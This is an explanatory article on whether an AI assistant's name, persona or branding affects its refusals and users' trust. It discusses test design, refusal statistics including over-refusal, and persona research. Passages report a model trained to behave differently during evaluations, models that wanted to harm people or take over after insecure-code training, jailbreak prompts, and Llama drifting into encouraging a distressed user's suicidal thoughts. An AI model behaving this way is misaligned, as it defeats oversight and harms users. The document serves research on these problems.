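# Whether an AI assistant's name and branding change its safety-relevant behaviour

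## What counts as a name, and where it enters an assistant

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Companies sell these programs under brand names, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Muse. Businesses and users often add other labels. A bank might deploy one of these assistants as "Ava", a cheerful clerk with a backstory, and a customer might then call Ava something else.

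Such labels could matter for safety. A system named Ava might decline different requests than it would without the name, or answer less truthfully when asked whether it is a machine. A customer might trust Ava's advice more than the same advice from an unnamed program, or tell Ava more about a debt or an illness. Which of these effects are possible depends on where the name appears in the system.

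### How a language model becomes an assistant

An assistant is built around a language model, which uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to assign a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word in a text. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers first train the model on an enormous collection of writing, repeatedly adjusting the weights to make the word that actually came next slightly more probable. After this first stage, the model is good at continuing text but not much else. Given a question, it may answer it or add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

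Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model further on sample conversations and reward answers that human raters or other models score highly. This gives the model a default helpful character, called the assistant persona, and a tendency to refuse harmful requests, such as one for a nerve gas recipe. Refusing a harmless request, such as how to "kill" a frozen computer program, is called over-refusal.

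The company that deploys the model then writes a system prompt, a text that precedes every conversation and describes what the model is and how it should act. It often contains an identity line, such as "You are ChatGPT". Any notes the service has stored about the user come next, followed by the conversation so far. The model receives all of this as one long text.

A little notation makes the consequence plain. The chance that the model produces an answer *y* is

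P(*y* | θ, *s*, *m*, *h*)

where θ stands for the weights, *s* for the system prompt, *m* for stored memory and *h* for the conversation up to that point. (Documents and search results, where the assistant uses them, count as part of *h*.) A name can affect the model only by changing one of these four things. An icon or a billboard changes none of them, at least not on the day it goes up.

### Four kinds of label

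The product name is the public brand and has the widest reach. It appears on the screen and often in the identity line. It also gets into the weights, because people write about famous products and developers train later models on that writing. A new name lacks this history. For example, training text that ends before September 2026 includes "dot" as an ordinary English word but not as the name of an OpenAI product.

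One product name can cover several models, which complicates any claim about how "ChatGPT" behaves. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), from October 2026 ordinary chats ran on GPT-6 Sol for subscribers to the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, and on GPT-6 Luna for users of the free plan and Go, another paid plan. A separate setting, also called Pro, ran on GPT-6 Astra. The models behind the name also change over time. OpenAI's *ChatGPT*, the index to its help pages, states that the company withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept it available to programmers. By then, people who had come to trust "ChatGPT" over the years were using a different model under the same name.

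Sol, Luna and Astra are examples of the second kind of label, the developer's model name. It identifies a particular set of weights. Users may see it in a menu, and programmers use it to choose which model to run. The model has no access to the menu, so it can give its model name correctly only if the name occurred in its training or someone has included it in the model's input.

Some companies use the same name for their models and their assistants. Anthropic sells an assistant named Claude that runs on models named Claude. Meta does something similar with Muse. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* reported the release of the model Muse Spark 1.1 in July 2026, two months before Meta launched the assistant Muse. "Muse refused" could therefore refer to a model or to a whole product, including its system prompt and filters.

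A persona is a character that someone assigns to a model, with traits, a role or a backstory. Most personas have a name, but they don't need one. ChatGPT offers ready-made personalities with labels such as Professional, Quirky and Candid, which are not proper names. The setting still clearly changes the output. In OpenAI's examples, which use the same prompt for each style, the Professional version answers a question about a rainy day with "a structured menu", while the Quirky one describes the rain as the sky's permission "to cocoon". OpenAI intends such differences, and wrote in *The power of personalized AI* that one user's customized ChatGPT "may respond very differently than another person's". A model can also have a name without a persona, if it receives "You are Ava" and no description of Ava.

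Deployers usually put a persona in the system prompt, where they can remove it by deleting a paragraph. A persona can also get into the model's weights, and deleting the paragraph won't remove it from there. ChatGPT once had a Nerdy personality that was fond of goblin metaphors. *OpenAI's Goblins*, by haverin, draws on OpenAI's own explanation to describe how the habit spread to users who had never opened the personality menu, some of whom found goblins in their code reviews. OpenAI retired the preset in March and traced the cause over the following weeks. Mentions of goblins had risen by 3,881% under Nerdy from one model version to the next, while they fell by 7% under Professional. The goblins were harmless, but a style that OpenAI offered as an option had spread into the model that everyone used.

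The last kind is the nickname, which a user gives to an assistant. In *OpenAI's Dots*, a review of OpenAI's new personal agent, Voorhees (2026) named his agent "Puck" after the sprite in *A Midsummer Night's Dream*. Other users let the assistant choose. TechRadar's *Why do so many AI chatbots call themselves Nova?* (August 2026) found that this is common and that a surprising number of chatbots choose Nova.

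A nickname can enter an assistant in several ways, and the user probably won't notice all of them. If the user types it, it becomes part of the conversation. If the service saves it as a note, it comes back in later conversations as stored memory. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says that a dot "starts with context from ChatGPT memory". If the user fills in a name field in the app's settings, the software may copy the name into the system prompt or only display it at the top of the window, and the user can't tell which by looking.

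### Two routes, and an overnight renaming

A name can therefore have an effect by two routes. On the model route, the name changes the model's answers, either because it is in the text the model processes or because it affected the model's weights during training. On the user route, a person sees or hears the name and behaves differently, whatever the model does.

A name affects users largely through anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits such as feelings or intentions to things that are not human. In Sataua's *A Clippy marketing moment with Muse* (2026), Justin Joseph, who teaches public relations at Boston University, suggests that people who meet a cute and friendly character may infer that the agent behind it is also safe and trustworthy before they have seen much of its work. This is an informed guess, and Joseph offered no experiment to support it.

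Some humanlike cues have very little effect. England's Department for Education has told makers of conversational learning tools that their products should not refer to themselves as "I", because it fears that children will form unhealthy relationships with them. *Should an AI tutor for kids say "I"?* (Hills and Henkel, 2026) discusses a study that compared a chatbot using "I" with one using "The system". The wording made no difference to how humanlike or trustworthy the chatbot seemed, though adding a voice did make it seem more human. The participants were adults, and a pronoun is not a name, so the study doesn't settle what effect a name like "Ava" would have. But it is evidence against assuming that any humanlike wording must have an effect.

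Suppose a company decides to rename its assistant from Harbor to Rosie. It could change only the heading, icon and app store listing that users see, leaving the identity line as "You are Harbor". Or it could change only the identity line, to "You are Rosie", in which case users would still see the Harbor name and branding.

| Outcome | New name on screen only | New name in system prompt only |
|---|---|---|
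| Refusals on a fixed set of test requests | Cannot change, apart from chance | Could change |
| Refusals in everyday use | Could change, if users write differently | Could change |
| The name the model gives when asked | Harbor, unless the user has brought up Rosie | Probably Rosie |
| A user's trust before the first answer | Could change | Cannot change |
| What users reveal over several weeks | Could change | Could change, but only through the answers |

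The first row follows from the formula. A new heading changes neither the weights nor the text the model receives, so a tester who sends the same thousand requests on both days samples from the same distribution of answers each time. If the refusal rate differs by more than chance would explain, something other than the heading must have changed.

Everyday use is harder to interpret because users supply part of the input. Someone who sees the new name on screen and types "Good morning, Rosie" puts it into the model's input. Someone else may find Rosie easier to talk to than Harbor and start asking about medication instead of train times. The company's logs could then show more refusals after the renaming, even though the model would treat any given request exactly as it did before. An analyst with only the logs might well conclude that the new name had made the model more cautious.

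In the system-prompt version, the user doesn't know about the name and can react only to the model's answers. If the answers don't change, the name can't affect the user's trust or openness. But if the model introduces itself as Rosie under a heading that reads Harbor, the user learns about the name and has a reason to wonder what else the company has altered.

None of this shows that the "could change" cells do change, or by how much. A model might give practically the same answers as Rosie and as Harbor. But it does show that different effects need different kinds of evidence. Trust can't be measured by testing a model without users, and a survey of users who saw two logos provides no evidence about refusals.

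### Dots, Muse and Clawd

Assistants' names became a visible part of the business in autumn 2026. On 29 September, OpenAI introduced Dots, which are agents, or assistants that carry out tasks over hours or days with access to a user's apps. Fried (2026), in *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*, described them as the company's answer to Muse. The Wall Street Journal reported on the fashion for cute mascots soon afterwards. According to InternetUA's *Милі персонажі від OpenAI, Meta та Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of that report, OpenAI showed pink, blue, green, yellow and purple characters named Iggy, Felipe, Jojo, Todd and Alfred. Users can change both the look and the name.

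OpenAI told Sataua that users can also get started without picking a character or a name. It said it offers them because names and distinct looks help people tell agents apart when several share a workspace. That makes sense for a team, but it explains less about private subscribers, since OpenAI started with one dot per user and they had no others to confuse it with.

Voorhees's Puck has several labels at once. The product names are ChatGPT and, within it, Dots. The model name at launch was GPT-6 Astra, and Puck is a nickname. Whether Puck also has a persona is less clear, because Iggy and Alfred, as OpenAI presented them on stage, differed in name and appearance, and visual details such as a purple coat don't establish a personality. If the app passes the word "Puck" to the model, the name can affect both the user and the model from the first message. If the app only displays the word,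 the name can't affect the model until Voorhees types it.

Meta launched Muse on 8 September and later added Jolly, a fuzzy mascot with rosy cheeks that users can customize. Users can also name their agent, so a person using Muse may see Jolly and address the agent as "Max". According to InternetUA, a life-size Jolly danced with visitors at Meta's September conference and helped the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, demonstrate the product. Jolly now also appears on billboards and in television advertisements.

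Clawd came about with less planning. Sam McAllister, an Anthropic employee, used Claude in 2024 to make a retro pixel crab for a product demonstration. Developers liked the crab, and it became the mascot of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic gives away Clawd merchandise at developer events but doesn't use the crab in its consumer advertising. The assistant is still named Claude. Clawd is about as close as current practice comes to a label shown only to people, although articles about the crab can end up in the training text of later models.

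Observers disagree about why companies do this. The critic Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm, told Sataua that the mascots are "entirely marketing". The branding consultant Allen Adamson told the Journal that people accept a thing and stop fearing it once they have given it a name. When Morning Consult polled 1,300 consumers for the newspaper, more than half agreed that AI poses an existential threat to society, and almost 70% worried that it could replace people at work. The poll cannot show that a name reduces these fears, so Adamson's claim remains a professional's hunch.

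The hunch matters more for agents than it did for chatbots, because an agent needs permission to do things. Sataua cites a Vogue Business survey in which 72% of respondents said they would not share card details, and only 31% would hand their shopping to an AI agent even if it understood their taste. If a nickname and a rosy-cheeked character made people more willing, they would be granting real access because of branding. But users never see the character on its own. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, which announced the extension of Dots to Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December, shows five fuzzy characters above a promise that a dot will catch an unexpected increase in an internet bill. A subscriber who comes to trust Puck may be responding to the name, the character's appearance, or the money saved.

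## How to separate the effect of a name from what comes with it

To find out what a name does, a tester has to change the name and leave everything else alone. The bare-name effect is the change in behaviour when only the name differs. Let R(*s*) be the share of a fixed set of requests that a model refuses under system prompt *s*. The effect of renaming Harbor to Rosie in the identity line is then

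R(*s* with "Rosie") − R(*s* with "Harbor")

with the weights, the stored memory and the requests held fixed. The same idea works for people. A researcher can assign users at random to see either "Harbor" or "Rosie" above identical answers, and compare how far each group trusts them.

The name "Rosie" may suggest warmth to users and to a model trained on their writing. The definition counts the effects of such associations as effects of the name, but not the effects of a description written beside it. Titles are harder to classify, since "Dr Ava" gives the assistant a profession as well as a name.

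### Why most comparisons do not isolate the name

In practice, a name usually comes with other instructions, as *Jais 2* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic and English models, shows. The developers' system prompt gives the model's name as Jais, after the highest mountain in the United Arab Emirates, and lists the three organizations that built it. It also instructs the model to refuse help with explosives, cyberattacks and fraud, to avoid defamatory or hateful content, and to protect people's privacy.

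The developers then ran about 5,800 questions from an Arabic safety benchmark with and without this prompt. The average share of safe answers rose from 88.66% to 92.21% for the smaller model, and from 88.27% to 95.63% for the larger one. The safety rules probably caused most of the increase. But the experiment compared only the full prompt with no prompt, so it cannot show how much of the larger model's 7.36-point gain came from the name, the reference to the mountain or the ban on explosives. Testing one prompt with the name but no rules, and another with the rules but no name, would have helped separate their effects. With all four results, the developers could also have seen whether the rules work better when the model has a name.

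The first version of the Jais prompt, described in *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023), combined a name, an origin and safety rules. *Jais 3* (2026) compares the whole deployed prompt with no prompt at all, which can't isolate the effect of the name. The developers were trying to make a product safer and had no particular reason to run the extra tests that would. They also trained the new models on 79,300 examples of questions about the models' name, maker and nature, in 26 languages, so deleting the system prompt doesn't remove the name from the weights.

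Other labels contain an instruction of their own. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), a "Safety Monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on one set of attacks from 53.2% to 70.9%. A model could infer from those two words alone that it should refuse more, so the label would be more than a name even without the rest of the persona.

A finding of no effect can mislead in the same way. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models misuse what they remember about users, compared system prompts in the style of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and found no systematic difference. But the researchers replaced whole prompts, so the effects of the names and the instructions could have offset each other, and they used only 50 samples. The bare name still needs to be tested. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) suggests doing this to learn whether personas affect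 refusals through their traits or merely by giving the model an identity.

### A bare-name test

A clean test would send the same requests to the same model under each of the conditions below. In this example, the model's real name is Harbor, and a competitor sells an assistant called Beacon.

| Condition | Identity line | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| No name | None, or "You are an AI assistant" | Whether having a name matters at all |
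| Several invented names | "You are Velt", "You are Rosie" | How much the choice of name matters |
| Real name | "You are Harbor" | The effect of what the model learned about its own name |
| Rival's name | "You are Beacon" | The effect of another product's reputation |
| Negated name | "You are not Beacon" | Whether the word matters without the identity |
| Paraphrases | "Your name is Harbor", "This is Harbor" | Ordinary sensitivity to wording |

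The no-name condition needs both versions because adding "You are Rosie" to an empty prompt adds a sentence as well as a name. The test needs several invented names because any one of them may have peculiar associations. If the assistant refuses more often as Rosie than it does unnamed, but not as Velt, the cause is something about "Rosie" rather than having a name. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) used the negated condition as a control to check that a product name did not influence models merely by appearing in the prompt.

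Paraphrases matter most for interpreting the result, because models react to changes that ought to be irrelevant. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) ran essentially the same test on another part of the system prompt, the current date, which many models receive automatically. They set six open models to choose the most probable next word every time and confirmed that a rerun with the same date reproduced every answer exactly. Then they changed only the date, on test questions whose answers did not depend on it.

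Changing one plausible date to another switched a median of 6.6% of the questions between a correct and an incorrect answer. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3%, about as many as changing the number of questions the software processed at once. The overall scores hardly changed, because most of the switches cancelled out. If the same experiment with names changed 5% of answers, the name might matter only about as much as a one-day change in the date.

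Zahran and colleagues found steadier results for refusals, which they tested with 200 prompts from XSTest, a benchmark that pairs harmful requests with harmless ones that look similar. No plausible date significantly changed how often any model refused the harmless requests. However, for the two models that reason before answering, changing the date changed 10–14% of individual outcomes, while keeping the date and processing the prompts in a different order changed 8–9%. A name's effect has to be distinguishable from this variation.

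The same study shows how the choice of requests can mislead a tester. The researchers collected 786 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, that had all worked on one small model under one date. Under eight other plausible dates, only 68–85% of them still worked. The rate fell because the researchers had selected prompts that succeeded once, and some of those successes were fragile, not because the other dates made the model safer. A company could make the same mistake by trying Rosie on only the requests that Harbor handled badly. Rosie would look safer even if the name had no effect, so the tester should choose the requests before seeing either model's answers.

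Whoever scores the answers shouldn't know which name the model was given. A model called Rosie may state its name in an answer, so the tester can remove names from the answers before a person or another model classifies them.

### Less willing to refuse, or worse at telling requests apart?

Suppose the test is clean and Rosie refuses fewer harmful requests than Harbor. The model may be worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones when it is called Rosie, or it may distinguish them equally well but refuse less often. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates these two explanations.

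Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Discriminability (d') and criterion (c) are

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. It gives 0 for 0.50, about 1.28 for 0.90 and about −1.28 for 0.10. One way to picture the formulas is that every request has a score for how dangerous it looks, and the model refuses everything above a cut-off. The scores of harmless requests form one bell curve, and those of harmful requests form another further to the right. d' is the distance between the two peaks, and c is the position of the cut-off relative to their midpoint, so a lower c means the model refuses more of both the harmless and the harmful requests.

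Here are Harbor and two possible results for Rosie:

| | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbor | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.56 | 0 |
| Rosie, less willing to refuse | 0.80 | 0.05 | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Rosie, worse at telling requests apart | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 |

Both versions of Rosie refuse 80% of harmful requests, so a tester who used only harmful requests could not tell them apart. In the middle row, d' falls only from 2.56 to 2.49, while c rises from 0 to 0.40. The renamed model is less willing to refuse but about as good at recognizing which requests it should refuse. In the bottom row, the model complies with more harmful requests and refuses more harmless ones.

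A change in c can still be dangerous. In the middle row, the model answers 20% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for Harbor, and over-refuses half as often. Whether that is an improvement depends on what people ask for, so the change would be welcome in a cooking assistant but alarming in one that gives advice on chemistry.

A real safety prompt shows the shift in the other direction. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a system prompt raised one model's refusals of harmful requests from 59.0% to 78.5%, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests from 13.2% to 24.0%. The formulas give a small increase in d', from 1.34 to 1.50, and a much larger fall in c, from 0.44 to −0.04, so most of the gain came from the model refusing more requests of both kinds. Personas can instead produce the pattern in the bottom row. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models with an assigned persona followed more harmful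 requests and refused more harmless ones at the start of conversations.

### What instructions do to refusals

The largest study to apply these formulas to system prompts is *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026). It tested 13 models with eight families of prompts, each of which gave the model a different priority. The "Answer" prompts asked for direct help, and the "Refuse" prompts put safety first. The other six told the model to clarify unclear requests, rely on sufficient evidence, offer safe alternatives, follow higher-priority instructions, treat quoted text as untrusted, or analyse harmful text without acting on it.

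The researchers wrote three versions of each family: vague, explicit, and explicit with a fallback for uncertain cases. Each version had three wordings, making 72 prompts in total. Ten open models received the same 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests under every prompt. Llama-3.1-8B, one of those ten models, did the first round of classification on every answer without being given the prompts.

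The table gives effect sizes as partial eta squared, which is the share of variation a factor explains after excluding variation due to the other factors.

| Factor | Effect on d' | Effect on c |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity of the prompt | 0.014 (not significant) | 0.188 |

The choice of model mattered far more than the prompt. Prompt instructions mostly changed how willing a model was to refuse. Average c was 0.302 under the Refuse prompts and 0.553 under the Answer prompts, and the difference had the same direction in all 13 models. Clearer prompts also produced more refusals, with c falling from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.363 for those with a fallback, but d' stayed close to 2.4. Prompt families differed somewhat in d', such as 2.46 for Answer and 2.25 for Evidence, but the direction of these differences varied from model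 to model.

The results for the most capable models are much less certain. Because of the cost, Gupta and Tanwisuth based the refusal analysis for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28–30 requests each. When they compared all 13 models on the same 28 requests, only eight were harmful, so each harmful request accounted for 12.5 percentage points of H. The overall pattern held in that comparison, with prompt family explaining 0.060 of the variation in d' and 0.215 in c, and it also held for the ten open models alone. These checks support the general finding, but they are weak evidence of how any one of the three frontier models responds to a particular prompt.

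The labelling of answers is another weak point. One human rater agreed with the automated labels on 72 of 105 answers, and most of the disagreements involved answers that offered a safe alternative. The formulas count these answers as "not refused", the same as full compliance. If a model called Rosie declined more gently to give a recipe for a weapon and offered a history of arms control instead, c could rise even though the model gave no dangerous help. A bare-name test should therefore report safe alternatives separately.

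Gupta and Tanwisuth varied instructions, and none of their 72 prompts contains a name, so their study provides no estimate of a name's effect. It does provide an effect size for comparison. The average gap in c between telling a model to answer and telling it to refuse was 0.25. For a model with a d' of 2.4, that is the difference between refusing 74% and 82% of harmful requests, and between refusing 4% and 7% of harmless ones. The invented result for Rosie, a shift of 0.40 from a name alone, would be larger than this. A real name effect is likely to be a good deal smaller, and so harder to detect.

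### How many requests a test needs

Suppose that Harbor refuses 10% of harmless requests and Rosie refuses 12%. In a service with millions of users, two percentage points would mean a great many unnecessary refusals. A common standard is to accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and to require an 80% chance of finding one that does. The number of requests for each name is then approximately

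n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88] / (0.12 − 0.10)² ≈ 3,800

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small differences take many more requests to detect. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% would take only about 200 requests per name. By the same calculation, the 250 harmless requests that Gupta and Tanwisuth used would be enough to reliably detect a rise from 10% to about 19%, but not to 12%.

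The 3,800 requests must also be independent. Asking 100 questions 38 times each produces 3,800 answers, but they mostly measure behaviour on those 100 questions very precisely. Near-copies of a request have the same problem.

Sending identical requests to both versions can reduce the number of requests needed, because the tester can ignore those that get the same result from both. Suppose that 4% of harmless requests change from answered to refused when Harbor becomes Rosie, and 2% change the other way. The net difference is still two percentage points, but a matched-pairs test would need only about 1,200 requests. If ordinary wording changes cause many more switches in both directions, much of this reduction is lost.

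A researcher who compares 20 harmless names with Harbor at the 5% threshold should expect one of them to look significant by chance. Dividing the threshold by 20 guards against this, but it raises the requirement in the original calculation to about 7,300 independent requests per name.

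## Why a name could change what a model does

Changing "You are Harbor" to "You are Rosie" replaces one word in what may be a very long input. That word might matter more than most for two main reasons. The model may have learned facts about an assistant with that name, or the name may be a clue to what kind of character is speaking.

### Names and the text behind them

Suppose a model's training text includes several articles saying that an AI assistant called Harbor never discusses medication. Later, a company deploys the model with "You are Harbor" in its system prompt. The articles aren't in the prompt, but the model might still behave as they describe, because the name connects the prompt to what the model learned in training.

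Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested whether a model given a chatbot's name would behave as its training data had described that chatbot. They invented seven chatbots and gave each a task. Pangolin answered in German, Aardvark gave a country's international calling code, and Quokka replied to everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". They trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on descriptions of these chatbots but not on examples of their replies. They then gave it a chatbot's name and a question, without repeating the description.

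When the model was trained on a single description of each chatbot, copied 300 times, it performed the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training. Using 300 different paraphrases raised the score to 17%, and adding examples of three other chatbots doing what their descriptions said raised it to about 37%. The paraphrases may have helped partly because they varied the word order. A model that learns "A is B" doesn't automatically learn "B is A", so it may need to see the name in different positions.

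The results for Pangolin were mixed. In the main test, the largest GPT-3 model scored zero on answering in German, although it scored 100% as Quokka. In a harder version, the prompt mentioned Pangolin's maker or another description instead of the name, so the model had to combine two facts. There it answered most questions in German, but only with one wording of the prompt, which was different from the wording that produced the zero.

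Even a weak link between a name and a behaviour can matter if later training strengthens it. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues rewarded a small Meta model, LLaMA-7B, for writing positive film reviews, with a bonus ten times as large for writing in German. The prompts were in English and asked how Pangolin would respond. A model that had trained on Pangolin's description learned to earn the bonus, and after 500 training steps it used German in 88% of its answers. A model trained without the description never learned to do so. German was much less common when the prompts named other chatbots, so the behaviour was largely specific to Pangolin's name.

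*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a more recent experiment that used a real model's own name. In 2025, Hua and colleagues trained Nvidia's Llama Nemotron on documents stating that Llama Nemotron added type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code expects) to its Python code only during evaluations. The trained model did add them when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. This matters for safety because tests are less informative when a model behaves differently during them. But the evaluation triggered the behaviour, so the experiment is better evidence that the documents influenced the model than that the name in them did.

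Famous products also have conflicting descriptions. One article might praise Harbor's caution while another describes it as reckless. In a third experiment by Berglund and colleagues, two invented news sources gave conflicting accounts of what various chatbots did, and one source was right 75% of the time. For new chatbots, the model's answers matched the more reliable source in 92% of cases. The experiment tested only whether the model could state the description, which is easier than acting on it.

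### Names as clues to a character

The second explanation, which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic call the persona selection model, doesn't require any text about the assistant. In their account, a model that has to continue a story about a man who wants the same job as his friend needs some representation of the man's ambitions and loyalties. The first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text, therefore produces a model that can simulate a huge range of characters, including real people, fictional villains and earlier chatbots. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

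On this view, an assistant's behaviour depends largely on what the Assistant is like, and anything in the input that bears on this could change the answers. A name might do so. In an idealized form,

P(*y* | *x*, name) = Σₖ P(*y* | *x*, *k*) × P(*k* | *x*, name)

where *y* is an answer, *x* is the rest of the input and *k* stands for each character who might be speaking. The name affects the last term, the probability of each character.

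As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are only two possible characters, a careful one who gives a hostile answer 1% of the time and a hostile one who does so 50% of the time. Post-training has made the careful character 999 times as probable as the hostile one. The company then picks a name that is 50 times as common in text about the hostile character. The odds in favour of the careful character fall to 999 to 50, and hostile answers rise from about 1.0% to 3.3%. If post-training had left the odds at only 99 to 1, the same name would raise hostile answers from 1.5% to 17%. The same name could therefore be harmless in one model and a serious problem in another.

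The evidence for the persona selection model comes mostly from training that has unexpectedly broad effects. When researchers trained models to write insecure code, the models also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. This broader change did not occur when the requests in the training examples asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain the difference by asking what sort of character would write each answer. Someone who secretly inserts a security flaw is probably malicious, while someone who writes one on request is just following instructions.

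In another experiment, training a model to use archaic bird names led it to give 38 as the number of US states, which was correct in the late nineteenth century. This is perhaps the best analogy for an assistant's name, because a few unusual words changed who seemed to be speaking, even on topics unrelated to birds. However, the experiment retrained the model, whereas a line giving the assistant a new name doesn't change its weights.

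Assistants also describe themselves in ways that make more sense for a character than for a program. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Tice and colleagues in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the first stage of training made the finished assistant behave worse. This supports the idea that an AI's reputation can affect its successors, though the experiment concerned AI in general rather than one product name.

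Marks and colleagues are "overall unsure" how complete their account is. At one extreme, the underlying model might have goals of its own and only play the Assistant. At the other, it might have no goals and just run the character, like an operating system running a program. A third possibility is that post-training creates a simple router that switches between characters. If the router responded to names, a new name could cause an abrupt switch instead of the gradual shift described by the formula.

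Some safety behaviour also seems to extend beyond what the model writes as the Assistant. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document about making anthrax, with no user or assistant in it, the model always changed the subject. The few internal features that appear only after post-training often relate to refusal. A model might therefore keep refusing the most dangerous requests whatever its name, while its tone or description of itself changes more easily. Marks and colleagues offer another explanation, that the Assistant's traits carry over into everything the model writes.

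Their intuition is that their account did not become less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training. But they expect that even more post-training could produce behaviour that no character explains.

### What researchers see inside models

A model represents each word in a text as a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list layer by layer before predicting what comes next. Researchers can compare these activations when the same model plays different characters.

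Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, did this with three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five prompts for each of 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and asked every version the same 240 questions. They kept the answers in which the model really played the role and averaged the activations for each role. They did the same for the model's ordinary answers. The Assistant Axis is then

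average as the Assistant − average across the roles

This gives a direction in the space of possible activations. Any answer has a position along it, with answers given as a consultant or reviewer near the Assistant's end and those given as a ghost or bard near the other. This direction closely matches the one along which the roles differ most. The same pattern appeared in Gemma before post-training, which fits the claim that post-training selects a character from an existing range.

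A model's position on the axis affects the name it gives itself. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen that it was a debugger and asked its name, it answered "Qwen". When they shifted its activations away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. In this case the change of character produced the new name. The study's role prompts can't be used to test whether a new name also changes the character, because they contained descriptions. For example, one prompt quoted in Anthropic's summary of the study presents an angel as "a celestial guardian embodying pure benevolence".

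Conversations can also move a model along the axis without an assigned role. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 exchanges. The tested models stayed near the Assistant's end when the conversation was about coding or writing, but drifted away from it when the conversation resembled therapy or discussed the nature of AI. In one conversation that drifted, a simulated user in distress became attached to Llama. Llama at first described its purpose as providing help, but later claimed a special relationship with the user and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. When the researchers replayed the conversation and kept the activations within their normal range, Llama's replies identified the distress and suggested contact with other people.

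Drift away from the Assistant made harmful answers more likely, but distance from the Assistant accounted for only about 15–27% of the variation in the rate of harmful answers (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. So if a name does change the character, it matters which character the name suggests.

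The user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in the model's position, so it could outweigh a name in the system prompt. People who nickname an assistant may also confide in it more, which could make it drift more even if the nickname itself had no effect.

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied personas in finer detail using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to something recognizable, such as teaching or childlike speech. Researchers can strengthen or suppress a feature and see how the model's answers change.

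The study compared Gemma-3-4B as the ordinary Assistant, as a story author and as four personas: Jamy, a janitor at a CD store; Jane, an English teacher; a factory robot; and Poppy, a dog. The personas kept many of the Assistant's features. A feature that makes the model validate a user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of answers from the Assistant and from each persona. On average, features for the Assistant's typical habits were active in 82% of its answers and 57% of the personas' answers, but in almost none of the stories. A feature for being Gemma, a language model built by Google, remained active in 11–68% of answers, depending on the persona.

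Danilov and colleagues also found features that separate speaking as a character, which they call Immersive Simulation Mode, from describing how one would play it. One of these features was active in 45% of Jane's answers and at least 97% of the other personas' answers. It was active in only 4% of the Assistant's answers overall, but in 23% when the user expressed stress. In a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, emotional conversations had no such effect at first, but by the fourth exchange immersion reached the level seen with an assigned persona. Llama still kept repeating safety refusals in three of the 12 conversations, so immersion doesn't necessarily stop a model from refusing.

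Both studies used open models far smaller than today's leading assistants. Lu and colleagues relied on simulated users, and Danilov and colleagues analysed replies of only 50 tokens, or a few sentences. The personas in the Gemma study also came with a job or a species. The researchers didn't test a bare name, but the continuity they found makes it plausible that one would leave most of the Assistant in place, because it supplies less information.

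### Velt, Jane and Sydney

The explanations make different predictions for different names. Everything in this table is a prediction.

| Name | If names point to text | If names are clues to a character | Inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velt, newly invented | No specific effect until people write about Velt | Little change, unless the old name helped to identify the Assistant | Stays near the Assistant's end |
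| Jane, a common human name | Little effect, because the text describes countless Janes | A somewhat more human speaker | Keeps most of the Assistant's features |
| Sydney, Bing's former chatbot | Imitates what people reported about Bing | A more emotional and hostile speaker | Moves away from the Assistant's end |

The closest finding on invented names is Berglund and colleagues' baseline. Before training on the descriptions, GPT-3 performed the chatbots' tasks only 2% of the time, so their names alone had essentially no effect on those tasks. The baseline doesn't measure what a model loses when its old name is replaced. If identity training like the Jais team's also tied careful behaviour to the old name, replacing that name with Velt could weaken the behaviour even though Velt has no associations. Experiments that swap real product names test this possibility better.

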